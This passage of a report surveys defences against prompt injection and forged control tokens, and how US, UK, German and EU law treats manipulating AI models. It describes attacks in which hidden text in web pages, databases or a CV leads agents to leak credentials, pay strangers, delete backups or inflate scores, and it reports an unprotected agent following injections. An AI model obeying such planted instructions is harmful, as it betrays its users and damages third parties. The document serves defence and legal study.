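On 30 longer office tasks, the gate blocked all attacks, while the unprotected agent followed 6 of the 30 injections. Without an attack, the agent fully completed 4 tasks with the gate and 5 without it. The cryptography took less than 1.2 milliseconds for a whole plan. But under attack, tasks took about 18 times as long because the agent had to make a new plan each time the gate blocked an action.

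The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Someone has to know the steps and the limits on each step's arguments before the agent starts. This is realistic for paying a regular bill but not for open-ended research or programming, which Weng and colleagues explicitly exclude.

### Gates without signatures

A program can also restrict an agent's actions without cryptography. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares four such systems.

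| System | How it decides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness follow each piece of data, and fixed rules determine which data a tool may use | People have to assign the rules by hand, and it is unclear how often the agent gets stuck |
| Progent | Rules allow or forbid particular tool calls | It doesn't control text answers, and an injection may mislead a model that updates the rules |
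| Conseca | A model writes rules for each task from trusted information, and a program enforces them | It checks actions one at a time, so a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one |
| ControlValve | A model maps out the permitted sequences of actions in advance, and another judges each action | The first model may write rules that are too loose |

In Weng and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, FIDES reduced the attack success rate on DeepSeek-Chat from 69.4% to 19.4%, but the rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 44.4% to 50.0%. Progent did much better. When the researchers compared it with NCS on another model, Kimi 2.6, neither system allowed any unauthorised actions.

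The signatures therefore gave no measurable advantage over Progent's unsigned rules in that comparison. The attackers could only plant text, and a program that checks every action against fixed rules stops that kind of attack whether or not the rules are signed. A signature helps if someone can alter the rules, for instance in transit from the staff member to the server, or if an auditor later needs to establish who approved a payment.

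### Encoding untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can recognise it at every point. Neelou and colleagues list three forms. Delimiting puts markers around the text, datamarking inserts a special character between the words, and encoding rewrites the whole text in a format such as Base64, which represents data with 64 common characters. The model must then decode the encoded text before using it.

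Encoding resembles encryption, but it has no key, so anyone can reverse it. It also doesn't stop the model from obeying the text after decoding it. In Weng and colleagues' tests, spotlighting reduced successful attacks only from 69.4% to 63.9% on DeepSeek-Chat and from 44.4% to 41.7% on GPT-4o-mini. They don't say which form of spotlighting they used, so encoding might do better than these figures.

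Attackers also use encoding. Villa and colleagues note that a model may understand a harmful request in Base64 but fail to refuse it, a failure that unusual token splits can also cause. An operator who encodes every outside document could in principle weaken the model's refusals in the same way, although none of these tests measured that.

### Keeping prompts secret

Internet services normally encrypt prompts on their way to the server and check that nobody has altered them. This stops the attack in which Geh and colleagues intercepted a harmless request and appended a re-split instruction, provided the interception happens on the network and not inside the service. The server decrypts the prompt when it arrives, so the service's staff or an intruder may be able to read it.

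Confidential hardware reduces this risk. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory and can produce a signed statement identifying the program that is running. The user's software checks the statement and sends the prompt only if the program is the expected one. The prompt is readable inside the protected area, where the model processes the same tokens as usual.

With homomorphic encryption, the server never decrypts the prompt at all. Somani and Cherukuri (2025) describe it in *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* as a way for models to process confidential data in the cloud. The toy RSA key from the restaurant example can illustrate the idea. This time, the user encrypts a number by raising it to the power 17 and taking the remainder after division by 3233:

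2 → 1752
3 → 1211

The server multiplies 1752 by 1211, divides the result by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 824. The user decrypts 824 with the private key, 2753, and gets 6. The server has multiplied 2 by 3 without learning any of the three numbers. Real systems use other methods that can also add and that hide the numbers much better. A language model performs billions of additions and multiplications for every token, and each takes far more computation when the numbers are encrypted.

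The same example shows why encryption doesn't guarantee that a message is unchanged. An intruder who intercepts 1211 can multiply it by 1752 and send on 824 without knowing the original number. The recipient decrypts this to 6 instead of 3. A signature or a MAC would reveal the change.

Somani and Cherukuri also present encrypted prompts as a defence against prompt injection, drawing partly on Chan's proposal. This confuses secrecy with permission. In Chan's design, the server stops the attack by refusing the action, which would work equally well if everyone could read the prompt.

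Encrypting prompts doesn't stop a hostile user, who can encrypt a jailbreak as easily as any other request. It doesn't stop a poisoned document either, because the victim's own software fetches the document, encrypts it with the victim's key and sends it to the model with the rest of the prompt. If the model computes correctly on encrypted input, it gives the same answer as it would to readable text, so an injection that works on readable text also works when encrypted.

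Secrecy can even make attacks harder to detect, because a service that can't read its customers' prompts can't search them for invisible characters or log them for an investigator. It can run a guard classifier inside the protected hardware or on the encrypted text, but if only the user holds the key, only the user can see the result. The user's software would then have to block the prompt, which doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

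### Signed jailbreaks, poisoned sources and stolen keys

A user with a genuine key can sign a jailbreak. Gates on actions don't help if the user only wants a harmful answer, because they don't control the text a model produces. The signature may later serve as evidence of which key someone used to send the request. A MAC would be weaker evidence, since the service could also have produced it.

A trusted source can also carry an injection. Weng and colleagues describe how this might happen in a finance department. An attacker plants an instruction in a tax database, one agent copies it into a quarterly report, and an employee approves the report without noticing the instruction. Another agent then reads the approved report and emails confidential data to the attacker. Their gate would block the email, because sending it isn't part of the signed plan. But if the attacker had planted a false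 figure instead, the gate would have let the report reach its intended readers with the error.

Peh suggests marking "authoritative database records" as trusted, and the test prompt told the model to carry out instructions only from trusted fences. An instruction planted in such a database would therefore have a valid signature, and the model would have permission to obey it. The same can happen when a program inserts a customer's name into an instruction and then signs the result. If the customer enters a command instead of a name, the program signs that command on the operator's behalf.

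All the guarantees fail if an attacker obtains the signing key. Both Peh and Weng et al. assume that this doesn't happen. For real deployments, Peh recommends using a separate key for each level of trust, keeping the most important keys in tamper-proof hardware, and replacing the keys that sign everyday prompts every 30 to 90 days. If nobody notices a theft, a key with a 90-day life remains in use for another 45 days on average. It may be useful to the thief for longer, because Peh also recommends that gateways keep old public keys to verify earlier fences. A thief could sign a new instruction with the old key and backdate it.

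An attacker may not need to steal a key. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, the agent signs each new prompt itself, so an injection that misleads the agent can produce a malicious prompt with a genuine signature. The checking program would then stop the attack only if the policy forbids the action.

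## When manipulating a model is a computer crime

Hacking laws exist for cases like that of a thief who uses a stolen password or signing key to get past a barrier meant to stop everyone but the owner. Token manipulation is often harder to classify. A customer who types an adversarial suffix into a chatbot is using an account and a text box the provider supplied. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never connect to the victim's computer.

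No statute appears to mention token manipulation. The main hacking laws of the United States and the United Kingdom don't refer to tokens, prompts or language models, so prosecutors would have to rely on offences that legislators wrote for break-ins, viruses and sabotage. Scholars disagree about how broadly those offences apply.

### Access and damage

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. The table summarises its most relevant offences, based on the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

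| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(4) | Either kind of access, to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 1 year, or 10 if it causes serious harm; more for injury or death |
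| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization and damaging it | Intentional access, recklessness about damage | 1 year, or 5 if it causes serious harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing both damage and loss | Intentional access | 1 year |

A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. "Loss" means the victim's costs, such as the cost of investigating an attack and restoring data. Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year and damage to ten or more computers. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

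Victims can also sue, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000. The Act doesn't let them sue over negligently designed software, so they can't use it against a developer merely for building a model that is easy to manipulate.

Three of the five offences, (a)(2)(C), (a)(4) and (a)(5)(A), apply to a person who already has permission to use the computer. Because (a)(5)(A) doesn't depend on access, it is important for attacks that arrive in somebody else's documents.

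### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court interpreted "exceeds authorized access" in the case of Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but department rules forbade searches for private purposes. In June 2021 the Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

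The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Suppose a hospital clerk's password opens the appointment calendar but not the medical records. Looking up a neighbour's appointment out of curiosity breaks hospital rules but not the CFAA, because the gate to the calendar is up. Using a software flaw to read the neighbour's medical records is a crime, because the gate to the records is down.

The government had argued that a person's purpose matters too. The Congressional Research Service explains that this would have tied the crime to terms of service and other private policies. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Court's warning that this reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

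Breaking an AI company's terms of use is therefore probably not a federal crime by itself. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reads the decision this way. But in a footnote quoted on Lawfare, the Court left open whether only technical limits count as a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whose brief the footnote cites, wrote there that the footnote puzzled him because the case seemed to be about whether a policy mattered.

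### Kilovaty's case for treating a jailbreak as hacking

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that getting past a model's content limits can violate (a)(2). The essay calls this prompt injection, but its main examples are jailbreaks. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers use code to determine which content a system may produce.
2. A user who knowingly bypasses that code gets past a closed gate.
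3. The answer is information obtained from a computer, even if the model composes it on the spot.
4. Designing a prompt for this purpose is a deliberate act, so the access is intentional.

The longer article, Kilovaty's *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), describes the offence as exceeding authorized access. That wording fits a customer with a valid account better than "without authorization", the phrase the essay mostly uses.

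The argument relies partly on a comparison with SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Many websites insert a visitor's text into a database command. If the site does this carelessly, an attacker can type symbols that end the visitor's part of the command and start a new command, which the database then runs. A forged control token similarly lets the attacker's text end one message and start another with more authority. Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty concludes that prompt injection should be too.

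SQL injection typically exposes private data that the website never offered to visitors, so the comparison is strongest when a forged token makes an agent reveal another customer's records. It is weaker for an ordinary jailbreak, which gets a new answer from a model the customer already has permission to query.

Kilovaty also uses the adversarial suffix as evidence of intent. In the essay's example, a chatbot refuses to write a post encouraging drunk driving but writes one after researchers add a string of letters and symbols. A user is unlikely to type such a string by accident. Other kinds of token manipulation leave less obvious evidence of intent. Someone can copy invisible characters into a chat without knowing it, and a re-split request looks like ordinary text unless the service has logged the token identifiers. Intent is only one element of the crime, so although a suffix may prove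 that a user wanted to evade a refusal, the prosecution still has to show that the refusal was a gate.

### Real barriers and speed bumps

Many website restrictions make access less convenient without determining who may enter. Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) calls these "speed bumps" and argues that getting around them is not a crime. They include terms of use, hard-to-guess web addresses, blocks on particular internet addresses, and article limits that a reader can reset by deleting cookies. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, are a close case because they look like password checks, but they count as speed bumps because they show everyone the password.

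Kerr argues that a real barrier requires authentication, meaning that the computer checks whether the visitor is someone with the right to enter. Guessing another person's password is like picking a lock, even if the password is weak, because the type of restriction matters more than its strength.

A chatbot's refusal normally fails this test because it depends on what the user asks, not who the user is, and no password would make the model answer. The result might be different if a provider reserved some answers for verified biologists by giving them accounts with weaker filters, and someone used a suffix to get those answers from an ordinary account.

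Kerr also considers access unauthorized when someone breaks into a system by using a command contrary to its intended function, much like entering a house through the chimney. Kilovaty could argue that adding a suffix does this. But a chatbot's intended function is to respond to whatever text its users type, so misuse is hard to define.

Kilovaty adopts a "code-based" approach. Kerr proposed a test of that kind about ten years before the 2016 essay, then replaced it with authentication because it was too hard to say when someone had circumvented a restriction in code. Language models make this even harder, because refusal training changes the probabilities of a model's answers but doesn't install a rule that blocks them. A plain request that the model usually refuses may therefore succeed if the user repeats it often enough. It would be odd for the successful attempt to be a federal crime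 when its wording was identical to that of the failed ones.

Kilovaty acknowledges that the distinction between a barrier and a speed bump is hard to apply to AI, and suggests that the user's intent and the content of the answer may matter more. Those factors might be a sensible basis for a new offence, but the test in *Van Buren* is which parts of a computer the person could enter. Under present law, a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text seems a weak case for prosecution.

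### The "areas" inside a model

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) are more cautious. They think that prosecutors can make a reasonable case against many prompt attacks, but that the outcome often depends on what counts as a separate "area" of a model.

If a stranger has no right to use a system, any prompt that retrieves information from it almost certainly violates (a)(2). For a customer with an account, Albert and colleagues find two readings in the Supreme Court's opinion. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area. A customer who types into the usual chat window enters no such area, and is more like a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an off-limits area is enough, so extracting private training data could be a crime even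 if the customer never left the chat window.

The way a model works supports the narrower reading for jailbreaks. All the text reaches the model in a single sequence, and the weights are not divided into folders with separate permissions. Treating a model as one large database seems more likely to narrow liability than widen it for a customer with an account, because a system with only one area contains nothing off limits to that customer. Albert and colleagues, however, write that this treatment would widen liability.

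An agent connected to tools may have separate permissions for a mailbox, a payroll database and another customer's files. If a user makes the agent open one of those without permission, the case looks much more like those the CFAA already covers than one in which the user manipulates only the model.

### When text causes damage

Under (a)(5)(A), the prosecution must prove that the person knowingly caused a transmission and intended it to cause damage, but it does not have to identify areas. A prompt probably qualifies as a transmission, since one court that Albert and colleagues cite defined the term as covering "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

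Damage is harder to prove. Courts have generally held that copying or revealing confidential information isn't damage, so extracting a system message or private training data would not be enough. But interfering with a service can count as damage, as one court found when a union's supporters disrupted a company's communications by making too many calls and sending too many emails. By the same reasoning, an attack may qualify if it slows a model for other customers, or if it corrupts a model's stored memory and changes its answers to other people. A jailbreak that affects only the attacker's own conversation probably doesn't qualify.

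*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests a broader reading. In its example, a subtly altered image sent to a bank's software causes the bank to lose money, and the paper counts that financial harm as damage. The Act defines loss separately, however, so the prosecution would probably have to show that the image impaired the software or its data. Albert and colleagues similarly stretch (a)(5)(C) by suggesting that the cost of responding to an attack could be enough without any damage, although the current text requires both damage and loss.

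A defendant can also dispute causation, because models sometimes behave unexpectedly without any attack. With a log of the token identifiers, an investigator could run the input many times with and without the suspicious tokens and compare how often the harmful behaviour occurs.

A defendant might also argue that a prompt is speech protected by the First Amendment. Albert and colleagues think courts would be more receptive to this argument if the prompt were in English rather than a programming language. An adversarial suffix or a forged control token would be harder to defend as speech, because it expresses little and its effect is mainly technical.

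### Instructions planted for someone else's agent

Khanna (2026) argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that indirect prompt injection escapes the gate test. The attacker puts text on a page they control. The victim's agent has permission to read the page and use the victim's accounts, so it passes every gate legitimately. The attacker never enters the system, and the agent can't form criminal intent.

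The problem is more serious for some attacks than for others. Khanna lists hidden instructions that security researchers have found, including ones to leak credentials, make a $5,000 payment and delete backup directories. Deleting backups is clearly damage, so (a)(5)(A) could apply without proof of access. The wording "causes the transmission" also doesn't require the attacker to send the text directly to the victim. Khanna questions whether a sentence on a web page counts as a command, and whether an agent's own decisions break the causal chain. The first doubt seems smaller when the page contains a forged control token, whose only purpose is to change how software handles the text.

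Leaking credentials is harder to charge as a computer crime, because copying is not damage and the prosecution would have to prove access. The fraud offence in (a)(4) also requires access, but prosecutors could instead charge the $5,000 payment as wire fraud, an older crime that doesn't depend on accessing a computer. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that prosecutors will add a wire fraud charge in many cases involving attacks on AI systems.

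Albert and colleagues consider treating the unsuspecting user as a conduit, so that the access belongs to the attacker. They call this a novel theory that a court might reject. It has some support in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), under which someone who wilfully causes another to do an act is punishable as if they had done it themselves, if doing it themselves would have been a crime. An attacker who opened the victim's mailbox directly would be hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that making the victim's agent open it is no different, although it's unclear how a court would apply the rule to software.

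A recent appeals court decision about who "accesses" a website may help the defence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the case depended on this question, and Wu explains that the court identified the user as the one accessing Amazon, with help from a shopping agent on the user's own computer. If the victim is always the one who accesses the mailbox, then the attacker does not access it. Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. That proposal concerns companies that provide agents, but applied to prompt injection, it would treat the attacker as the one accessing the mailbox.

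### Three attacks compared

The table applies the elements of the CFAA to three attacks.

| Element | Suffix typed into a chatbot | Forged turn in a document that another person's agent reads | Altered tokenizer file on another person's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider allows it, unless the content limit is a gate | The victim's agent opens the files, so a court would have to attribute the access to the attacker | Breaking into the server is access without authorization |
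| Information obtained | Yes, if a generated answer counts | Yes, if the agent sends data to the attacker | Possibly, if the intruder reads files |
| Damage | Usually none | Yes, if the agent deletes or changes data; no, if it only copies data | Yes, because the edit corrupts a program's data |
| Evidence of intent | The suffix | The forged markers and the instruction | The edit and the break-in |
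| Strength of the case | Weak | Strong for deletion, uncertain for theft | Strong |

The tokenizer case is strong because the intruder enters the server and changes a file there. The case is harder to make if the attacker only publishes an altered copy for others to download, because there is no break-in. The prosecution would then have to rely on (a)(5)(A), which covers sending malicious programs. A contractor who secretly trains a customer's model to waste tokens does not break in either, since the contractor has permission to use the system. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), (a)(5)(A) applies equally to insiders and outsiders, so that permission would not be a complete defence. The customer would still have to show that slower answers amount to damage.

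### Proposed offences

Khanna proposes extending the definition of "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone makes an authorised system act outside the user's approved objectives. This would cover an agent that forwards private emails because of instructions on a web page. The amendment would also have to name the attacker as the offender, because the current definition describes the person who accesses the computer.

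The amendment's breadth is a bigger problem. A shop might add a line to its website asking AI agents to recommend its products, and a teacher might hide an instruction in an assignment to catch cheating. Both would push a model away from what its user wants. The opening of Khanna's article might also qualify, since it tells AI readers to find the article insightful. The amendment would also make a crime depend on a user's objectives, which the writer of a web page usually can't know. After *Van Buren*, courts might be reluctant to read such a rule broadly.

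Kilovaty would instead focus on the most dangerous results, such as malicious code and sexual images of children. Kilovaty points out that the CFAA makes obtaining information a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Instructions for a weapon may have no market price. The Act already partly solves this, because obtaining information is also a felony when done for financial gain or to further another crime or a civil wrong. A person who extracts malware to attack a company could therefore face a felony charge regardless of what the code is worth.

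An offence based on content would require a court to decide whether a particular answer was dangerous, since jailbroken answers are often vague or wrong. Safety testers also have to ask for forbidden material to find out whether a model will produce it, so the offence would need to require a harmful purpose to avoid covering them.

Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents involved in hacking criminally and civilly liable. Khanna's amendment instead targets the person who misleads the agent.

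### British and German law

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* depends less on who accessed the computer. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to succeed or target a particular computer. Someone who plants a forged turn so that an agent will send private emails seems to commit this offence, because the agent's computer performs the function and the attacker intends to get the data. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

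Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a program, hinder access to data or make data less reliable, or who is reckless about doing so. Temporary effects count, and "doing an act" includes causing one. The maximum sentence is ten years. Giving an instruction to delete backups or altering a tokenizer on someone else's server would probably be an offence. If an attack causes or risks serious damage to human welfare or the economy, for example by cutting off a water supply, section 3ZA raises the maximum to 14 years, or life in the most serious cases.

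Whether a jailbreak is a computer crime is doubtful in the UK too. Under section 17, authorisation depends on whether someone entitled to control the access consented to access of that kind. A provider could argue that it consented to ordinary questions but not to questions with a suffix found by search. This may be easier to argue than under *Van Buren*, but a court could still conclude that the customer had access to the model and merely misused it.

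British law also makes it a crime, under section 3A, to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer misuse offence. A researcher's liability for publishing attack code could therefore depend on how likely they thought it was that a reader would misuse it, an issue the main CFAA offences don't raise.

Germany's Criminal Code has separate offences for accessing data, altering data and committing fraud. Section 202a punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to access data not meant for them, with up to three years in prison. Jailbreaks raise much the same difficulty here as in the US, because a court would have to decide whether refusal training protects data or only influences answers. Section 303a punishes unlawfully deleting or altering data with up to two years in prison, and it clearly applies to the tokenizer attack.

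Section 263a, on computer fraud, applies when someone seeking unlawful gain causes a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for example with false data or through another unauthorised influence on the process. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section seems to cover a forged turn that makes an agent pay a stranger. That case is harder under US law, but under Section 263a the court wouldn't need to decide whether the attacker or the victim accessed the computer. The section would not cover an attack that makes an agent leak private emails but causes no financial loss.

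### Protecting people who test models

Broad offences can deter people who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA a longstanding obstacle to research on software and online platforms. According to Albert and colleagues, 23 AI experts called for legal protection for good-faith testing in March 2024, and more than 350 others signed an open letter with similar demands. They also note that good motives are no defence under (a)(2), because the prosecution has to prove intentional access, not intent to harm.

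Companies may threaten legal action even when prosecutors don't. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI described the newspaper's prompts as hacking. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces little risk under the CFAA, because nobody else controls access to the model. The risk falls mainly on tests of live services, which most people use, such as the MetaBreak experiments with forged turns.

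The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the Act. This reduces the risk of a criminal charge, but Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change its policy at any time. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing or a state from using its own hacking law. Because the policy concerns security flaws, a test of whether forged tokens expose private files should qualify, but a test of whether a suffix produces racist answers may not.

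Safe harbours are promises by AI companies not to take action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Albert and colleagues support safe harbours but also want changes to the statute. A promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors, but explicit permission to test a system makes the access authorized, and the crime requires unauthorized access. An operator could, for example, allow researchers to send forged control tokens from their own accounts, as long as they don't open other customers' data. Permission from the company that deploys an agent may not be enough if the test also reaches someone else's website or mailbox.

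Researchers also face legal risks outside hacking law. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers contracts, copyright and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Supporters of AI testing asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 so that researchers could examine models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' account rules, not section 1201. An exemption would not have changed the CFAA.

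In December 2025, Portugal added Article 8-A to its Cybercrime Law, creating a defence to certain offences for people looking for security flaws. To qualify, they must act only to improve security, do no more than is necessary, and promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal pay, and they must delete the data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

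Unlike a safe harbour, this protects a researcher even if the owner never agreed to the test. But it was designed for conventional flaws, and some of its conditions fit language models poorly. It may be impossible to repair a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, so the ten-day period might never begin. The article also excludes social engineering, which normally means deceiving people. Albert and colleagues compare prompt attacks to social engineering, and a Portuguese court might have to decide whether deceiving a model counts.

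## Duties to make models resist manipulation

A company that releases an easily manipulated model may break a duty to make it more secure, though it doesn't normally commit a crime. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets the most detailed duties. It covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act calls them providers, and calls the organisations that use their systems deployers.

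### Dates after the 2026 changes

The technical standards and national authorities that the Act relies on were not ready in time, so the EU postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026. The last three dates in the table come from the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: test and secure the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
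| Article 5(1a): safeguards against sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | Providers of any AI system that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of systems for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

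Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 deals most directly with manipulated input, but it doesn't bind anyone yet.

Article 55 has applied for more than a year, but the Commission could not enforce it at first. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

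Some high-risk systems will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. A system already on the market when the duty begins is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit before then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to release products early. Replacing the language model inside a product would probably count as a significant change, but nothing in the amendment confirms this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

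The amendment also stops Article 15 from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

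- manipulated training data
- manipulated pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

A forged turn in a document fits this description well, because an outsider uses it to make the model mistake their text for an instruction. A contractor who secretly trains a model to waste tokens has manipulated its training data. A tokenizer that an attacker alters after training is harder to classify, since the Act refers to components "used in training", but the general duty to resist outsiders still seems to cover it.

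The duty less clearly covers jailbreaks, because a customer with a valid account may not be an "unauthorised third party". But a regulator could rely instead on the reference to adversarial examples, which has no requirement about who writes the input.

The wording also leaves open how much resistance is enough. A 5% success rate might be tolerable for an attack that changes the order of search results but not for one that changes a medical dose. Article 15 gives no figure for either, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55 and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

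### Standards that could fill the gap

Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more precise. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act as far as the standard covers the duty.

The relevant draft standard, prEN 18282, deals with cybersecurity for AI systems and is meant mainly for companies that sell high-risk systems. According to the catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a security goal. The draft covers threats specific to AI, such as adversarial examples, and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

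The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026. Normally a formal vote follows, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the European standards bodies may skip it if the response to the draft is positive. They would then leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but a weakness pointed out during the consultation could remain in the first edition.

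The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the product's official declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

### A CV with a forged control token

Suppose a company sells software that uses an open-weight model to score job applications. An applicant adds hidden text to a CV. The text contains imitations of the markers that end a document and open a system message, followed by an instruction to give this applicant the highest score. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so Article 15 of the Act will apply to the software from 2 December 2027.

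The provider must show in its technical documentation that the system complies. Every model in Yang and colleagues' audit was vulnerable to forged control tokens, so the provider should assume that its own model is too. The table shows one way to meet each part of the duty.

| Part of the duty | Possible measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | An encoder that cannot turn an applicant's text into control tokens | Tests of every control token's name and many variations |
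| Detect | An alarm for text that imitates a marker | The share of planted attacks it catches, and its false alarms |
| Respond and resolve | A person checks suspicious CVs and corrects the scores | Records of a rehearsal |
| Control | Software that lets the model score CVs but not send emails or open other files | Tests in which the model attempts forbidden actions |

The encoder alone would not be enough, because a model may also follow ordinary tokens that imitate a marker. The provider therefore needs to test the complete system, for example by scoring each of 500 CVs with and without the forged message and counting how often the message raises the score by more than the normal variation between runs.

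Even if none of the 500 scores rises, the attack may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The provider could therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack works on fewer than 0.6% of similar CVs. This result doesn't cover attacks the provider hasn't tried, so the documentation should also include tests by people who know the defences and try to get around them.

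Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and the model's supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. For the CV software, this might include a full list of control tokens and the official hash of the tokenizer file. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open-weight model may never contact its developer, and it's unclear whether a standard licence would count as the agreement. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

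No independent body has to approve the CV software before its release. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. A regulator might therefore examine the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

Neither Article 15 nor the 2026 amendment requires signing, encryption or any other particular defence against forged control tokens. A provider that signed its prompts but left the tokenizer unchanged would have a weak case for compliance, because a signature doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the CV. The encoder is an easy repair, so the provider would struggle to argue that leaving it out was "appropriate".

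### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, according to *EU AI Act*, an unofficial summary. The European Commission says this affects only a few providers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware that runs it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that testing should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market.

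A voluntary code gives these duties more content. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. They also promise to do the following:

- test with techniques at least as good as the current state of the art, and match the skills of the attackers they expect
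- allow for the possibility that someone circumvents a safeguard when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable
- describe the safeguards and their limitations to the EU's AI Office
- have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable testers

To match a skilled attacker, an evaluation has to adapt its attacks to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did. Testing a model only against published adversarial suffixes would probably not be enough.

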